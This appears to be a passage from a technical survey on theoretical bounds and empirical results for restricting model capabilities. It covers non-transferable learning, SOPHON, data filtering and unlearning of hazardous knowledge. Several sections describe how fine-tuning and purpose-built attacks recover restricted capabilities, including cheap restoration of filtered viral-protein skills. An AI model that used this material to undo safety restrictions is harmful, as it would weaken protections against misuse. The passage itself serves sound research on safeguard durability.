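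If the adversary may change every weight of a restricted model, the class includes the ordinary classifier that the developer started from. For the picture classifier, λ* is then at most 0.10, as before, and the guarantee is at most 0.05. λ* can be large only for a class that excludes the ordinary classifier, such as the heads on one fixed representation. A bound for that class covers an adversary who retrains the head and leaves the layers below it unchanged. The remaining bounds can show only this narrow kind of durability.

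### When the same features need different answers

Mehra and colleagues prove a lower bound that shows what makes λ* large. A fixed representation assigns each input a point in feature space. Consider the rule that gives the correct source label for each point, and the corresponding rule for the target. (If inputs with different labels land on the same point, the rule takes their average.) Let L be the rate at which the two rules disagree, measured on source points or on target points, whichever is higher. With a small improvement to a constant, explained below, the bound is

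ε_T(h) ≥ L − ε_S(h) − D/2,

where D is the total variation distance between the source features and the target features, which runs from 0 to 2.

The proof is short. Suppose there are two labels, and the two rules disagree on 90% of target points. Wherever they disagree, the head must contradict at least one of them. Contradicting the target rule counts toward target error, so the target error plus the rate at which the head contradicts the source rule on target points is at least 0.90. If source error is 0.05, the head contradicts the source rule on 5% of source points. On target points it can do so at most D/2 more often. If D/2 = 0.10, then

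ε_T(h) ≥ 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.75.

This guarantees failure for every head on these features with a source error of 0.05 or less. But if the features of the two domains don't overlap at all, then D/2 = 1.00 and the bound is 0.90 − 0.05 − 1.00 = −0.15, which guarantees nothing.

Mehra and colleagues subtract all of D, the integral of |p_S − p_T| over feature space, where p_S and p_T are the densities of the source and target features. Subtracting D/2 is enough, because the probability of any event, such as the head contradicting the source rule, can differ between the two distributions by at most D/2. Subtracting D/2 also fixes a corollary in their paper that replaces the distance with √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. That replacement is valid for D/2 but not for D.

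A domain classifier puts a limit on how much this bound can ever guarantee. If some classifier can tell source features from target features with error rate e, then D/2 is at least 1 − 2e. Since L can't exceed 1, the guarantee is at most

2e − ε_S(h).

With a source error of 0.05 and a domain classifier that errs 4% of the time, the bound can't guarantee a target error above 0.03. The example's guarantee of 0.75 requires even the best possible domain classifier to err 45% of the time, which is close to chance. Zeng and Lu train their model so that a domain classifier succeeds, and every improvement in that classifier lowers the target error that this bound can guarantee.

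To get a guarantee, a developer would instead have to mix the domains and make their labels conflict. Drawings would need to have the same kinds of features as photographs, but with a drawn cat's features resembling those of photographed trucks. Proving that a model has this property would also be difficult, because the bound needs a proven upper limit on D and, as with d, a failed attempt to tell the domains apart doesn't provide one.

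Mehra and colleagues give an example that shows how much the target error can depend on the target labels. Two clusters of source points sit one above the other, with two clusters of target points beside them. The representation keeps only each point's height, so the source and target line up exactly and a head can classify the source almost perfectly. If each target cluster has the same label as the source cluster beside it, the target error is below 0.001. If the target labels are reversed, it is above 0.99. The features, the head and the source error are identical in the two cases, so a developer can tell which case applies only by checking target labels.

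Real networks can get into the second state. In their main experiments, Mehra and colleagues tested adaptation methods on source training data that contained some deliberately misleading examples. For one pair of handwritten-digit collections, they added mislabeled target images at a rate of 10%, and the target accuracy of a domain-adversarial network fell from 92.2% to about 1%. Random guessing would get 10% right, since there are ten digits. A network can't do that much worse than chance unless its answers depend on the correct label, which suggests that this one had learned to sort the target digits but gave them the wrong labels.

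### An example in which every head fails somewhere

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives the clearest case of conflicting labels, in one dimension. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 for those above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 for those below 3/2. A rule that assigns 1 only to numbers between −1/2 and 3/2 labels every input in both domains correctly, so λ* = 0 for any class that contains this rule.

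Now apply a representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no measure of distance can tell them apart. But source points above 1/2 have label 1, while target points above 1/2 have label 0. Each point needs opposite answers in the two domains, so whatever a head answers, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. For every head,

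ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) = 1.

The representation has raised λ* from 0 to 1. A head with a source error of 0.05 has a target error of exactly 0.95, and no head can do better on the target without doing worse on the source, however much data or computation is used to train it. Mehra and colleagues' bound gives the same number, since L = 1 and D = 0. This is the strongest possible guarantee for a fixed representation.

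The guarantee is also very easy to defeat. An adversary who doesn't care about source accuracy can take a head with no source errors, which gets every target point wrong, and reverse its answers. The reversed head has a target error of 0. This is consistent with the bound, because the source error is now 1 and the guarantee has fallen to 0.

The same reversal works in every two-label problem. A bound that guarantees a target error above 50% therefore also guarantees that the reversed head will do better than chance, and the higher the guaranteed error, the more accurate the reversed head. The most secure target error in these problems is 50%.

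The adversary doesn't even have to lose accuracy on the source domain. In the example, no single head can be right in both domains because the representation has erased the difference between them. But the adversary still has the original input, and can see whether it is a negative number or, in the running example, a photograph. They can keep the model's answers on source inputs and reverse them on target inputs, which gives zero error on both. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only heads that take the representation alone as input.

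With ten labels, the adversary can't simply reverse the model's answers, and the outcome depends on how the labels conflict. If every drawn cat has the features of a photographed truck, and the other classes are swapped just as consistently, a lookup table restores the right answers. If drawings of every class are instead scattered evenly among all ten classes of photograph, neither a lookup table nor a new head will help, because the features no longer indicate the class. That failure doesn't depend on the model's source error or the distance between the domains, and it lasts only as long as the adversary doesn't change the representation.

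### Bounds that use less information

The same paper proves a more general lower bound that needs no comparison of labels point by point. It uses only how common each label is in each domain. Let J_Y be the distance between the label proportions of the source and the target, and J_Z the distance between their features, both measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1. If J_Y is at least as large as J_Z, then

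ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ ½ (J_Y − J_Z)².

A head can't produce very different proportions of answers in two domains whose features look the same. Suppose 10% of source inputs and 90% of target inputs are labeled "yes." Then J_Y is about 0.73. If the features are perfectly aligned, J_Z = 0 and the two errors add up to at least 0.27. With a source error of 0.05, the target error is at least 0.22.

This bound is loose. In the same example, a head on aligned features must answer "yes" equally often in both domains, so the errors must add up to at least 0.80. The bound can also be zero when the domains conflict. In the one-dimensional example, each label applies to half of the inputs in both domains, so J_Y = 0 and so is the bound, although the errors sum to 1. The paper notes this limitation. Like Mehra and colleagues' bound, this one weakens as the features move apart, and it gives no information once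 J_Z reaches J_Y.

The paper's experiments agree with the direction the theory predicts. The networks learned to classify digits from one collection while training also pushed the features of a second collection, which contained the ten digits in different proportions, to match those of the first. Accuracy on the second collection rose within ten iterations, then gradually declined as training continued, even though accuracy on the first kept improving. This decline comes from forcing the two domains' features to match, whereas non-transferable learning usually tries to make them differ.

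*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) takes an approach that doesn't rely on a distance. It considers a learner with labeled source data and unlabeled target data, and asks how uncertain the target labels remain, given everything the learner has seen and a prior over the problems it might be facing. If U is the average remaining uncertainty per target input, in bits, and there are k > 2 possible labels, then any learner's expected target error is at least

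(U − 1) / log₂(k − 1).

With ten labels and no information about which is right, U is 3.32 bits and the bound is 0.73, reasonably close to the true error rate of 0.90. If the learner has narrowed the labels for each input to four equally likely ones, U is 2 bits and the bound drops to 0.32.

Unlike the others, this result applies to every learner, whatever its architecture or training time, and doesn't get weaker just because the domains are far apart. For a restricted model, though, the calculation would have to include everything the adversary knows. The released weights may still contain information about the target labels, which would lower U by an amount that nobody knows how to calculate. The adversary also has knowledge from outside the model. For example, someone who can recognize a cat in a drawing has almost no uncertainty about the label and can label the drawing themselves.

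## How much must a restricted model lose on permitted tasks?

The classical upper bound can't guarantee that a restricted model fails on the target domain, but it does prove something about what such a failure costs. Moving two terms across the inequality gives

ε_S(h) ≥ ε_T(h) − d/2 − λ*.

If the two domains are close and the developer wants a high target error, the model has to make mistakes on the source domain too. For example, if d/2 = 0.2, λ* = 0.05 and the developer wants a target error of 0.5, the source error must be at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.25. The bound allows a target error of up to 0.25 with no source error, and each percentage point above that raises the minimum source error by one point. This holds for every model in the class, so a better training method can't avoid the extra source error unless it also changes the architecture.

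Such numbers might arise if a developer wanted a model to fail a restricted exam in which 80% of the questions came from the same pool as a permitted exam, with the same correct answers, and the other 20% were specialist questions. Two models' disagreement rate on the restricted exam would then be 0.8 times their rate on the permitted exam plus 0.2 times their rate on the specialist questions. The rates on the two exams would therefore differ by at most 0.2, so d/2 would be at most 0.2 for any class of models.

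We can also count the mistakes directly. Getting every specialist question wrong adds only 0.2 to the model's error on the restricted exam. The other 0.3 has to come from the shared questions, so the model must get at least 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of those wrong. The permitted exam contains only shared questions, so the model's error there is also at least 37.5%. The bound of 0.25 is correct but lower than this, because it depends only on d and λ*, not on how the two exams overlap.

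### What the CIFAR and STL results imply

To predict before training how much a restricted model must lose on permitted tasks, a developer needs an upper limit on d. The usual estimate, from a domain classifier, gives only a lower limit. The inequality is easier to use in the other direction, on models that someone has already trained and tested.

Hong and colleagues' benchmark has the necessary figures for the CIFAR and STL images. A model restricted with a method called H-NTL labeled 87.2% of source images and 9.9% of target images correctly, so its errors were 0.128 and 0.901. Therefore

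d/2 + λ* ≥ 0.901 − 0.128 = 0.773.

The ordinary model's errors were 0.118 and 0.343, so λ* is at most their sum, 0.461, which leaves

d/2 ≥ 0.773 − 0.461 = 0.312.

Both models are VGG-13 networks, so they belong to the same class. The accuracies are averages over pairs of domains, but the inequality still applies to them because it holds for each pair and swapping source and target changes neither d nor λ*.

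On target images, the restricted model is wrong so much more often than the ordinary one that the two must disagree at least 55.8% of the time. On source images, both are usually right, so they disagree at most 24.6% of the time. The 0.312 is the difference between these two bounds. On an equal mix of source and target images, guessing "target" when the models disagree and "source" when they agree would be right at least 65.6% of the time, so networks of this kind can be used to distinguish the domains.

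The true divergence is probably much larger, because the ordinary model was trained only on source images, and a network trained on both collections would likely have a lower combined error. If that error were 0.25, d/2 would have to be at least 0.523.

The calculation doesn't show that the restricted model's own features separate the domains, because the ordinary model may not be one of the heads on those features. If it isn't, the large term for those features could be λ* instead of d.

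H-NTL lowered source accuracy by only one percentage point, so the unavoidable drop for these images is close to zero. Another method, SOPHON, lowered source accuracy by 18.7 points and still left target accuracy at 24.8%. The bound can't explain SOPHON's drop in source accuracy, because H-NTL's results show that d/2 + λ* is at least 0.773. SOPHON's target error was 0.752, so the inequality doesn't require any source error. SOPHON simulates fine-tuning during training to make the restriction harder to undo, and this may account for some of the drop.

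On harder image sets, the inequality can't show whether a loss was necessary. On DomainNet, the ordinary model got 45.6% of source images right and H-NTL's model got 33.3%, but the ordinary model's two errors add up to 1.445, which puts no useful limit on λ*. Comparing methods is more informative here. CUPI-domain, a third method, cut source accuracy to 0.8%, but its target accuracy was less than two points below H-NTL's, so the extra source loss came with almost no added restriction.

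### Dual-use knowledge

Developers of language models mostly worry about dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful applications. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that benign and hazardous requests use the same technical vocabulary and syntax, and that a model's early and middle layers represent them in similar ways. The representations diverge mainly in the deeper layers.

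The bound is strictest when the inputs are the same. Suppose a security engineer and an attacker paste in the same code and ask where the flaw is. The correct answer is the same for both, so if all their requests match like this, d = 0 and the two error rates are equal. A model that gives the attacker wrong answers half the time also gives the engineer wrong answers half the time. The developer can avoid this only by giving the model more information, such as proof of who is asking, which makes the inputs different.

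Two tasks can share skills without the bound forcing a loss on the permitted one. A question about a dangerous pathogen and one about baker's yeast might need the same biochemistry, but a network can easily tell them apart. The divergence is then large, and the bound permits a model that answers the yeast question perfectly and refuses the other. Shared skills matter when the developer wants to remove the knowledge instead of blocking the answer, because training that damages a shared skill hurts both tasks, an effect the inequality doesn't include.

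Computer security has examples of both kinds of overlap. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks, and attributes its skill at them to general improvement. According to Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in one of the company's tests, nearly matching the 80% of Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model. But Opus 5 produced working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Skill at finding flaws seems to improve with general coding ability, while skill at exploiting them seems easier to limit. This evidence is only suggestive, because withholding training is different from removing a skill that a model already has.

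Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The new model scored 61.2% on an internal coding benchmark in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3. But K3.1 Pro also had much more post-training, which could have offset any loss from the reduction. Measuring that loss would require a version of the same model without the reduction.

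### Measured trade-offs

Controlled experiments can better measure how much a restriction harms performance on permitted tasks. Most of them record a model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text, and the classical proof doesn't cover text generation. So they don't test the inequality, but they still show where the harm occurs and how much of it depends on the method.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Scores in biology, the closest permitted subject, fell slightly with the finer of their two filters, and scores in other subjects didn't noticeably change. A simple classifier using the filtered models' features could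 still distinguish medical words from other words almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's features. The filtered models' features therefore still separated the two domains, which is necessary for a restriction to sacrifice little performance on permitted tasks.

Some of the loss on permitted tasks came from the choice of filter. Rathi and Radford compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. When both filters impaired medical prediction equally, the token filter impaired biology less, because it kept the useful parts of mixed documents. The measured loss is therefore only an upper limit on the unavoidable loss, since another method may do better.

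The loss also depends on which permitted tasks one counts. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. Leaving out the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental topics, but better at culture, geography and history, because it used the same computation on fewer subjects. Their method, SGTM, confines what the model learns from biology articles to a small set of parameters and then deletes them. It removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did, and on general topics the resulting model matched an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

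An average source error can hide this kind of local damage. If neighboring topics make up 5% of the source domain and the error on them rises by 0.4, ε_S rises by only 0.02. But a developer can apply the inequality using only the neighboring topics as the source. If those topics are closer to the target, d is smaller and the minimum loss on them is higher.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested directly whether shared features increase the damage to retained topics. They trained six models of the same architecture on the same Wikipedia text, using SGTM for a different fraction of training in each and skipping its final deletion step. The more they used SGTM, the further apart the features of biology and other topics were, by MMD and two other measures. They then applied three unlearning methods, which try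 to remove knowledge from a finished model, and compared the damage to retained topics at the same rise in biology loss. With two of the methods, the damage was about four times as large in the ordinary model as in the models with the best-separated features. With the third, it was 1.3 times as large, and the error bars overlapped.

All six models belong to the same class and face the same two domains, so a bound over the whole class would give the same minimum damage for each. The fourfold difference must come from where unlearning started and how it worked. That difference may overstate how much the special training reduces damage, because Wybitul and colleagues measure damage from each model's own starting loss, which leaves out any damage the training had already done. They also note that this training may have changed more than the separation.

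For image generators, there is a separate theorem about overlap. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, consider erasing one concept, such as horses, while keeping others, such as donkeys. Each concept occupies a region in the space of the network's internal activations. Let κ be the fraction of the target's region that other concepts share, and ε the highest chance, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. If γ limits how far the edit moves the activations of other concepts on average, then

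γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L,

where L is the fastest rate at which the chance of drawing a concept can change as activations move. They estimate κ at 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles, so with the same ε and L, erasing horses requires three times as much disturbance.

None of the 13 methods tested combined strong erasure with good preservation of related concepts. STEREO, the most thorough, almost eliminated the targets, but its average score for preserving related concepts was 18.0. SEOT, a gentler method, scored 85.1, but prompts that hinted at the target without naming it brought it back 24.5% of the time. STEREO's preservation score also fell as overlap rose, from 32.0 for castles to 1.8 for dogs.

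The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that successful erasure must move every activation in the target's region, including any that a donkey prompt produces. An edit that distinguished donkey prompts from horse prompts by some other signal could avoid the limit. STEREO lost about two thirds of the neighbors even for castles, where the overlap is small, so some of the damage probably comes from STEREO rather than the overlap.

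### The cost of restricting and the cost of undoing

All of these results limit how well a developer can restrict a model, but not how easily someone else can undo the restriction. When an adversary recovers the capability, ε_T falls, and so does the minimum source error that the inequality requires. For the ordinary CIFAR and STL model, that minimum is at most 0.343 − 0.773 = −0.43, so any source error satisfies it.

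A large loss on permitted tasks doesn't guarantee resistance to transfer either. In the first example, the restriction raises source error by at least 0.25, but the restricted model's class still contains a model with a combined error of 0.05. The inequality doesn't bound how much training it would take to turn the restricted model into that one.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but stayed nearly as good on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Judged by how little the models lost on permitted tasks, this is a good restriction. Developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing model weights,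 according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). But fine-tuning on sequences from the missing viral families restored the lost performance, and the computation cost about $80 even for the largest models.

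## How does non-transferable learning degrade a model, and does it last?

Non-transferable learning (NTL) is the most direct attempt to restrict a model by increasing the distance between domains, because its training objective rewards the model for pushing the two domains' features apart. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and other researchers later changed or dropped that part of the objective. Comparing how well the restrictions in the resulting models hold up is the closest thing we have to a test of whether distance makes a restriction last.

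### The training objective

Each training step takes a batch of source examples and a batch of target examples, and computes three numbers from them. L_S and L_T are the losses on the source and the target. In its usual form, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. The third number is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two batches' features. Training then minimizes

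L = L_S − min(1, 0.1 · L_T · M), with M = min(1, 0.1 · MMD).

The training objective combines the ordinary source loss with a reward for failing on the target while keeping the two domains' features apart. The reward is capped at 1 because the target loss has no maximum. Without the cap, the model could keep improving its score by getting worse on the target, and the source loss would stop mattering. Once the reward reaches the cap, only a lower source loss can improve the score.

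If M is at its maximum of 1, the reward reaches the cap at a target loss of 10, where the model gives the correct label a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Guessing evenly among ten labels produces a loss of only 2.3, so the objective rewards confident mistakes much more than even guessing.

Wang and colleagues first considered a version without M, but worried that it would change the head and leave the features mostly alone. With M as a multiplier, the model gets no reward if the two domains' features coincide or if it still gets the target right. It therefore can't score well just by adding a flag that marks the domain and then ignoring it. But a large value of one factor can make up for a small value of the other. With M at 0.5, a target loss of 20 is enough for the full reward, so a good score doesn't prove that the features are far apart.

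The method comes in two versions. The target-specified version is for a developer who knows which domain to restrict and has labeled examples from it. Wang and colleagues tried it on every pairing of five digit datasets, and target accuracy usually fell to around 10%, the level of random guessing. In the most extreme case, it fell from 97.0% to 11.7%, while source accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

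The source-only version is for a developer who wants the model to fail on everything except the source. A second network generates altered copies of the source images at five set distances from the originals, in four directions at each distance, and training treats these copies as the target. For the same pair of digit collections, target accuracy fell to 14.7%. Results were less consistent elsewhere, and accuracy on one target collection stayed at 39.2%.

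Both versions had limits on harder images. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) reran them in *Improving Non-Transferable Representation Learning by Harnessing Content and Style*, with CIFAR as the source and STL as the target. With images 64 pixels wide, the target-specified version cut target accuracy from 67.6% to 9.9%. With images 32 pixels wide, it cut accuracy only from 61.6% to 49.6%. At that size, the source-only version left target accuracy at 63.5%, slightly above an ordinary model's.

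Wang and colleagues also tested whether the restriction lasts. They trained models to fail on source images that carried a faint pixel pattern, then applied six existing techniques for removing watermarks from networks. Accuracy on patterned CIFAR images was 14.8% before and between 12.9% and 15.0% after. This is good evidence that the restriction resists those six techniques, most of which fine-tune on source data. But none used labeled examples from the target, which an adversary who wants the target capability would presumably try to get. Wang and colleagues also predicted that adaptation methods without access to source data would fail against NTL, but later tests with unlabeled target data contradicted this.

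### What the information theory proves

Wang and colleagues justify their objective with information theory instead of the bound on target error. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits by which learning a reduces uncertainty about b. Let x be the input, z its features, y its correct label and n the domain it comes from. Their aim is to increase I(z; n), the information that the features contain about the domain. Proposition 1 in their paper can be written as

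I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(z; y | n).

The last term is the information the features contain about the label when the domain is already known. The proof starts from the fact that the network computes the features from the input alone, so the features can't contain more information about the label and domain together than about the input. The information they contain about the label and domain together equals I(z; n) plus I(z; y | n).

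Wang and colleagues use the proposition as a guide to increasing I(z; n). Making the features less informative about target labels raises the right-hand side. But the right-hand side is only an upper bound on I(z; n), so raising it doesn't necessarily raise I(z; n). Assuming that it does is the same mistake as inferring a high target error from a loose upper bound.

For example, suppose the two domains are equally common, each has ten equally common labels, and the features take ten possible values. At first, the value determines the label in both domains. The features then contain log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits about the input, all of it about the label, so the ceiling on I(z; n) is 0. Now suppose the features change for target images only, so that the ten values represent ten equally common brightness levels unrelated to the label. The features still contain 3.32 bits about the input, but their information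 about the label, averaged over the two domains, drops to 1.66 bits, so the ceiling rises to 1.66 bits. Yet I(z; n) is still 0, because every value is equally common in both domains and so doesn't indicate which domain an image came from.

The model in this example is also an excellent restricted model. It classifies every source image correctly and 10% of target images, and no new head can improve target accuracy because the features contain no information about target labels. But its MMD is zero, so the NTL objective does not reward its failure on the target.

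Another theorem in the paper would matter more for durability if it were true, but its proof depends on an assumption that often fails in real networks. According to the theorem, the features contain less information about target labels as the target loss rises, so a high enough loss would show that nobody could recover the capability by retraining the head. The proof assumes that once we know the model's answer, the features add nothing about the correct label. In a real network, the head computes the answer from the features, so the features contain at least as much information about the correct label as the answer does, and often more.

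The theorem can fail even when the features contain only the classifier's answer. The classifier from the first section gives the right label for 10% of drawings and the next label on the list for the other 90%. If it is confident, its target loss can be as high as we like. But its answer narrows the correct label to two candidates, one nine times as likely as the other, so it provides about 2.85 of the possible 3.32 bits of information about that label.

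The theorem about MMD is the most useful of the three results because it concerns I(z; n) itself, not an upper bound on it. According to the theorem, I(z; n) increases if MMD increases "to saturation", provided that the two domains have the same number of samples and each is symmetric around its center. The weak step in the published proof is the inference that a large MMD forces two sets of points apart. This doesn't follow from the earlier result the proof relies on, which is that a small MMD forces the margin between the sets to be small.

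A different argument gives a sound version of the conclusion. Let D again be the total variation distance between the two domains' features. Whatever part of the two distributions overlaps cancels out of the MMD. The part that doesn't overlap makes up a fraction D/2 of each, and for a kernel with values between 0 and 1 it can contribute a squared MMD of at most 2 · (D/2)². So

squared MMD ≤ D²/2.

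If the squared MMD is 1.62, then D is at least 1.8. The best possible domain classifier therefore errs at most 5% of the time, and the features contain at least 0.71 of the 1 bit needed to identify the domain. The MMD term increases I(z; n), as Wang and colleagues intended, and their estimate of I(z; n) also rose during training on digits.

Still, a model can encode information about the domain without failing on the target, as the ignored flag showed. The target loss in the objective makes the model fail, and this doesn't depend on any theorem. None of the three results covers what happens when someone else continues the training.

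### Later methods

Zeng and Lu's method, UNTL, drops the target loss and relies on the MMD term and domain classifier discussed earlier, so it needs no target labels. They tested it on pairs of sentences from five genres, with three possible labels, so chance is 33.3%. Average target accuracy was 35.3%, close to what the original method achieves with labels. The tenfold rise in MMD lowered source accuracy by only about one percentage point. Without the MMD term, average target accuracy was 43.1%, so in this method separating the source and target domains does contribute to the model's failure on the target.

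UNTL also has an optional key for authorized users. One form of the key is an adapter, a small module that transforms the input before the rest of the network processes it. The adapter has about 99,000 parameters, or 0.09% of the network's 109 million. The model's average target accuracy was 36.1% without the adapter and 74.4% with it, roughly what an ordinary model achieves. Nearly all of the ability must therefore have remained in the network, even though it scored close to chance without the key. Zeng and Lu trained the adapter and the network together so that the key would work, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to find a working adapter. But it does show that a model can have low accuracy and a large MMD and still retain a capability that a tiny change brings back.

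Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Model Barrier* that MMD neglects outliers because it compares averages over limited samples, and that it can harm recognition on the source because it ignores class. Their method, CUTI-domain, replaces the MMD term with an artificial domain between the source and the target. To create this domain, they take the mean and variance of the source features at several depths in the network, which they treat as a summary of visual style, and impose them on the target features. In each pass through the data, the model learns to succeed on the source and fail on one other domain, alternating between the target and the artificial domain. The idea is that if the model fails even on target content in source style, its ability on the source will not transfer easily to the target.

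H-NTL, the method in *Harnessing Content and Style*, also has no MMD term. Hong, Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained only to make two domains statistically different may learn the wrong differences. They imagine a wildlife park that wants its classifier for camels and sheep to be useless to a zoo. In the wild, camels stand in deserts and sheep on grass, so the classifier may learn to recognize the ground instead of the animal. It would then satisfy the objective, but small changes in the images could undo both the source accuracy and the restriction.

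H-NTL first trains a separate network to split each image into content, which must predict the label, and style, which must predict the domain. The released model then learns to imitate predictions based on content for source images and on style for target images. If style contains no information about the label, the model's target features should contain none either. Hong, Wang and colleagues include this condition in their definition of "optimal untransferability", and it is the right one for resisting a new head. They have to assume that it roughly holds, since style and content are related in real images. On the 32-pixel images where the original method failed, H-NTL cut target accuracy to 28.1%, an improvement but still well above chance.

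### Rehearsing the attack

All of these methods train the model to fail as released. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, train it to fail after fine-tuning. If φ is a fine-tuning procedure and φ(h) the model that it produces from h, SOPHON looks for a model h that minimizes

−(average of L_T(φ(h)) over many procedures φ) + μ · L_S(h),

where μ sets how much the source matters. This is the durable claim turned into a training objective, with a sample of simulated attacks in place of every model that an adversary could afford to make.

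Training alternates between two loops. In one, SOPHON fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on target data for 50 steps, using a randomly chosen learning rate and batch size, and measures the copy's error after every step. It then adjusts the original model to raise the errors that such fine-tuning produces. In the other loop, it trains the original on source data to restore performance there. Ordinary loss functions make the first loop unstable because the push toward more error grows with the error. Deng and colleagues therefore use losses whose push fades as the model approaches failure.

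SOPHON simulates fine-tuning because, according to the paper, no known formula reliably predicts how well a model will perform afterward. A certificate would be such a formula, or at least a one-sided bound on that performance. SOPHON samples attacks, so its protection could fail against an attack unlike those in the sample.

The main SOPHON experiment used a ten-class subset of ImageNet as the source and CIFAR-10 as the target. It compared an ordinary model, an NTL model and a SOPHON model after 20 epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning on the target. With all weights updated, the ordinary model reached about 85% accuracy on the target, the NTL model 84 to 87% and the SOPHON model 13 to 15%. A network trained from scratch reached 62.7%, so someone with this data and these fine-tuning methods would do better to train from scratch than to start from the SOPHON model. SOPHON kept source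 accuracy at 96.2%, compared with 99.6% for the ordinary model and 90.2% for NTL.

NTL slowed recovery at first, but its effect almost completely disappeared with further training. Starting from the released weights, the NTL model had 11.7% target accuracy after one epoch, compared with 42.8% for the ordinary model. After five epochs the figures were 72.5% and 78.5%, and by the end the gap was less than half a percentage point.

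SOPHON also tested its protection on an image generator trained on ordinary photographs, aiming to keep people from using it to make faces. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on faces, the protected generator's error was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch. For the classifiers, Deng and colleagues varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and architecture. With the architecture where the protection was weakest, target accuracy recovered only to 18.0%.

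### Five methods, the same attacks

These results come from the teams that designed the methods. NTLBench, a benchmark by Hong and colleagues, runs the same tests on five methods. The fifth, CUPI-domain, is closely related to CUTI-domain. The benchmark supports nine groups of datasets with more than 116 pairs of domains, five network architecture families and 15 attacks. The published attack results all use VGG-13 networks on CIFAR and STL, which have the same ten labels. Each attack used a tenth of the training data and ran for up to 50 epochs.

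The table shows accuracy in percent. For ordinary fine-tuning, it lists the highest target accuracy among four standard variants. An ordinary model starts at 88.2% on the source and 65.7% on the target.

| Method | Source, as released | Target, as released | Target after ordinary fine-tuning on source data | Target after purpose-built attack with source data | Target after fine-tuning on target data | Source after fine-tuning on target data |
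|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 83.9 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 23.9 |
| CUTI-domain | 85.1 | 10.7 | 10.9 | 61.0 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| H-NTL | 87.2 | 9.9 | 16.2 | 63.7 | 53.3 | 84.7 |
| SOPHON | 69.5 | 24.8 | 38.1 | 60.1 | 72.9 | 68.0 |
| CUPI-domain | 86.0 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 60.6 | 58.4 | 51.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on source data had little effect on most of the models, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' own durability test. SOPHON is the exception, and its source accuracy also rose, from 69.5% to as much as 83.4%. Much of the source accuracy lost under SOPHON was therefore easy to recover.

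The purpose-built attack also uses only source data, but it raised target accuracy to between 44% and 64%. After the attack, H-NTL, the best restricted model as released, was within two points of an ordinary model. The attack comes from Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*. They also found that NTL models perform badly on third domains that played no part in training, so the restriction did damage that source and target accuracy don't measure. In their own tests, they report target improvements of up to 72% with a tenth of the source data. They also tested a defense and found it effective.

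This result matters more than a reader might guess from its numbers, because source data is the easiest kind to get. Developers release a model for use on the source domain, so its users have source examples. If source data can break a restriction, an adversary doesn't need target examples.

With labeled target data, the attack's success depended on how much of the network the adversary retrained. Retraining only the final layer raised target accuracy by less than one percentage point for every method. Retraining all the weights raised it to between 38% and 73% for every method except CUTI-domain. As an earlier section explained, the classical bounds can guarantee failure only for heads on a fixed representation. In this benchmark, that guarantee would cover retraining the final layer, which fails anyway, but not retraining all the weights, which is the attack that works. A new head isn't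 always harmless, though. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, it reached 56.2% on their NTL model, compared with 44.5% on the ordinary model.

CUTI-domain probably resists attack less well than the target fine-tuning column suggests, where it looks like the most durable method. After the attack, the model classified 15.9% of target images and 13.3% of source images correctly, so it could barely do either task. Even a fresh network would probably learn more from 50 passes through labeled images, which suggests that the training run failed and that other settings might have worked. The same model reached 61.0% under the purpose-built attack with source data, and 63.8% under an attack that used target images without labels. Someone with labeled target images could ignore the labels and use that second attack.

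SOPHON's results are the hardest to reconcile. In the main experiment by Deng and colleagues, who designed it, a model protected by SOPHON had at most 15% accuracy after fine-tuning on target data. In NTLBench, accuracy recovered to 72.9%, the highest of the five methods. Differences in architecture probably don't explain the whole gap, since Deng and colleagues also tested a VGG network.

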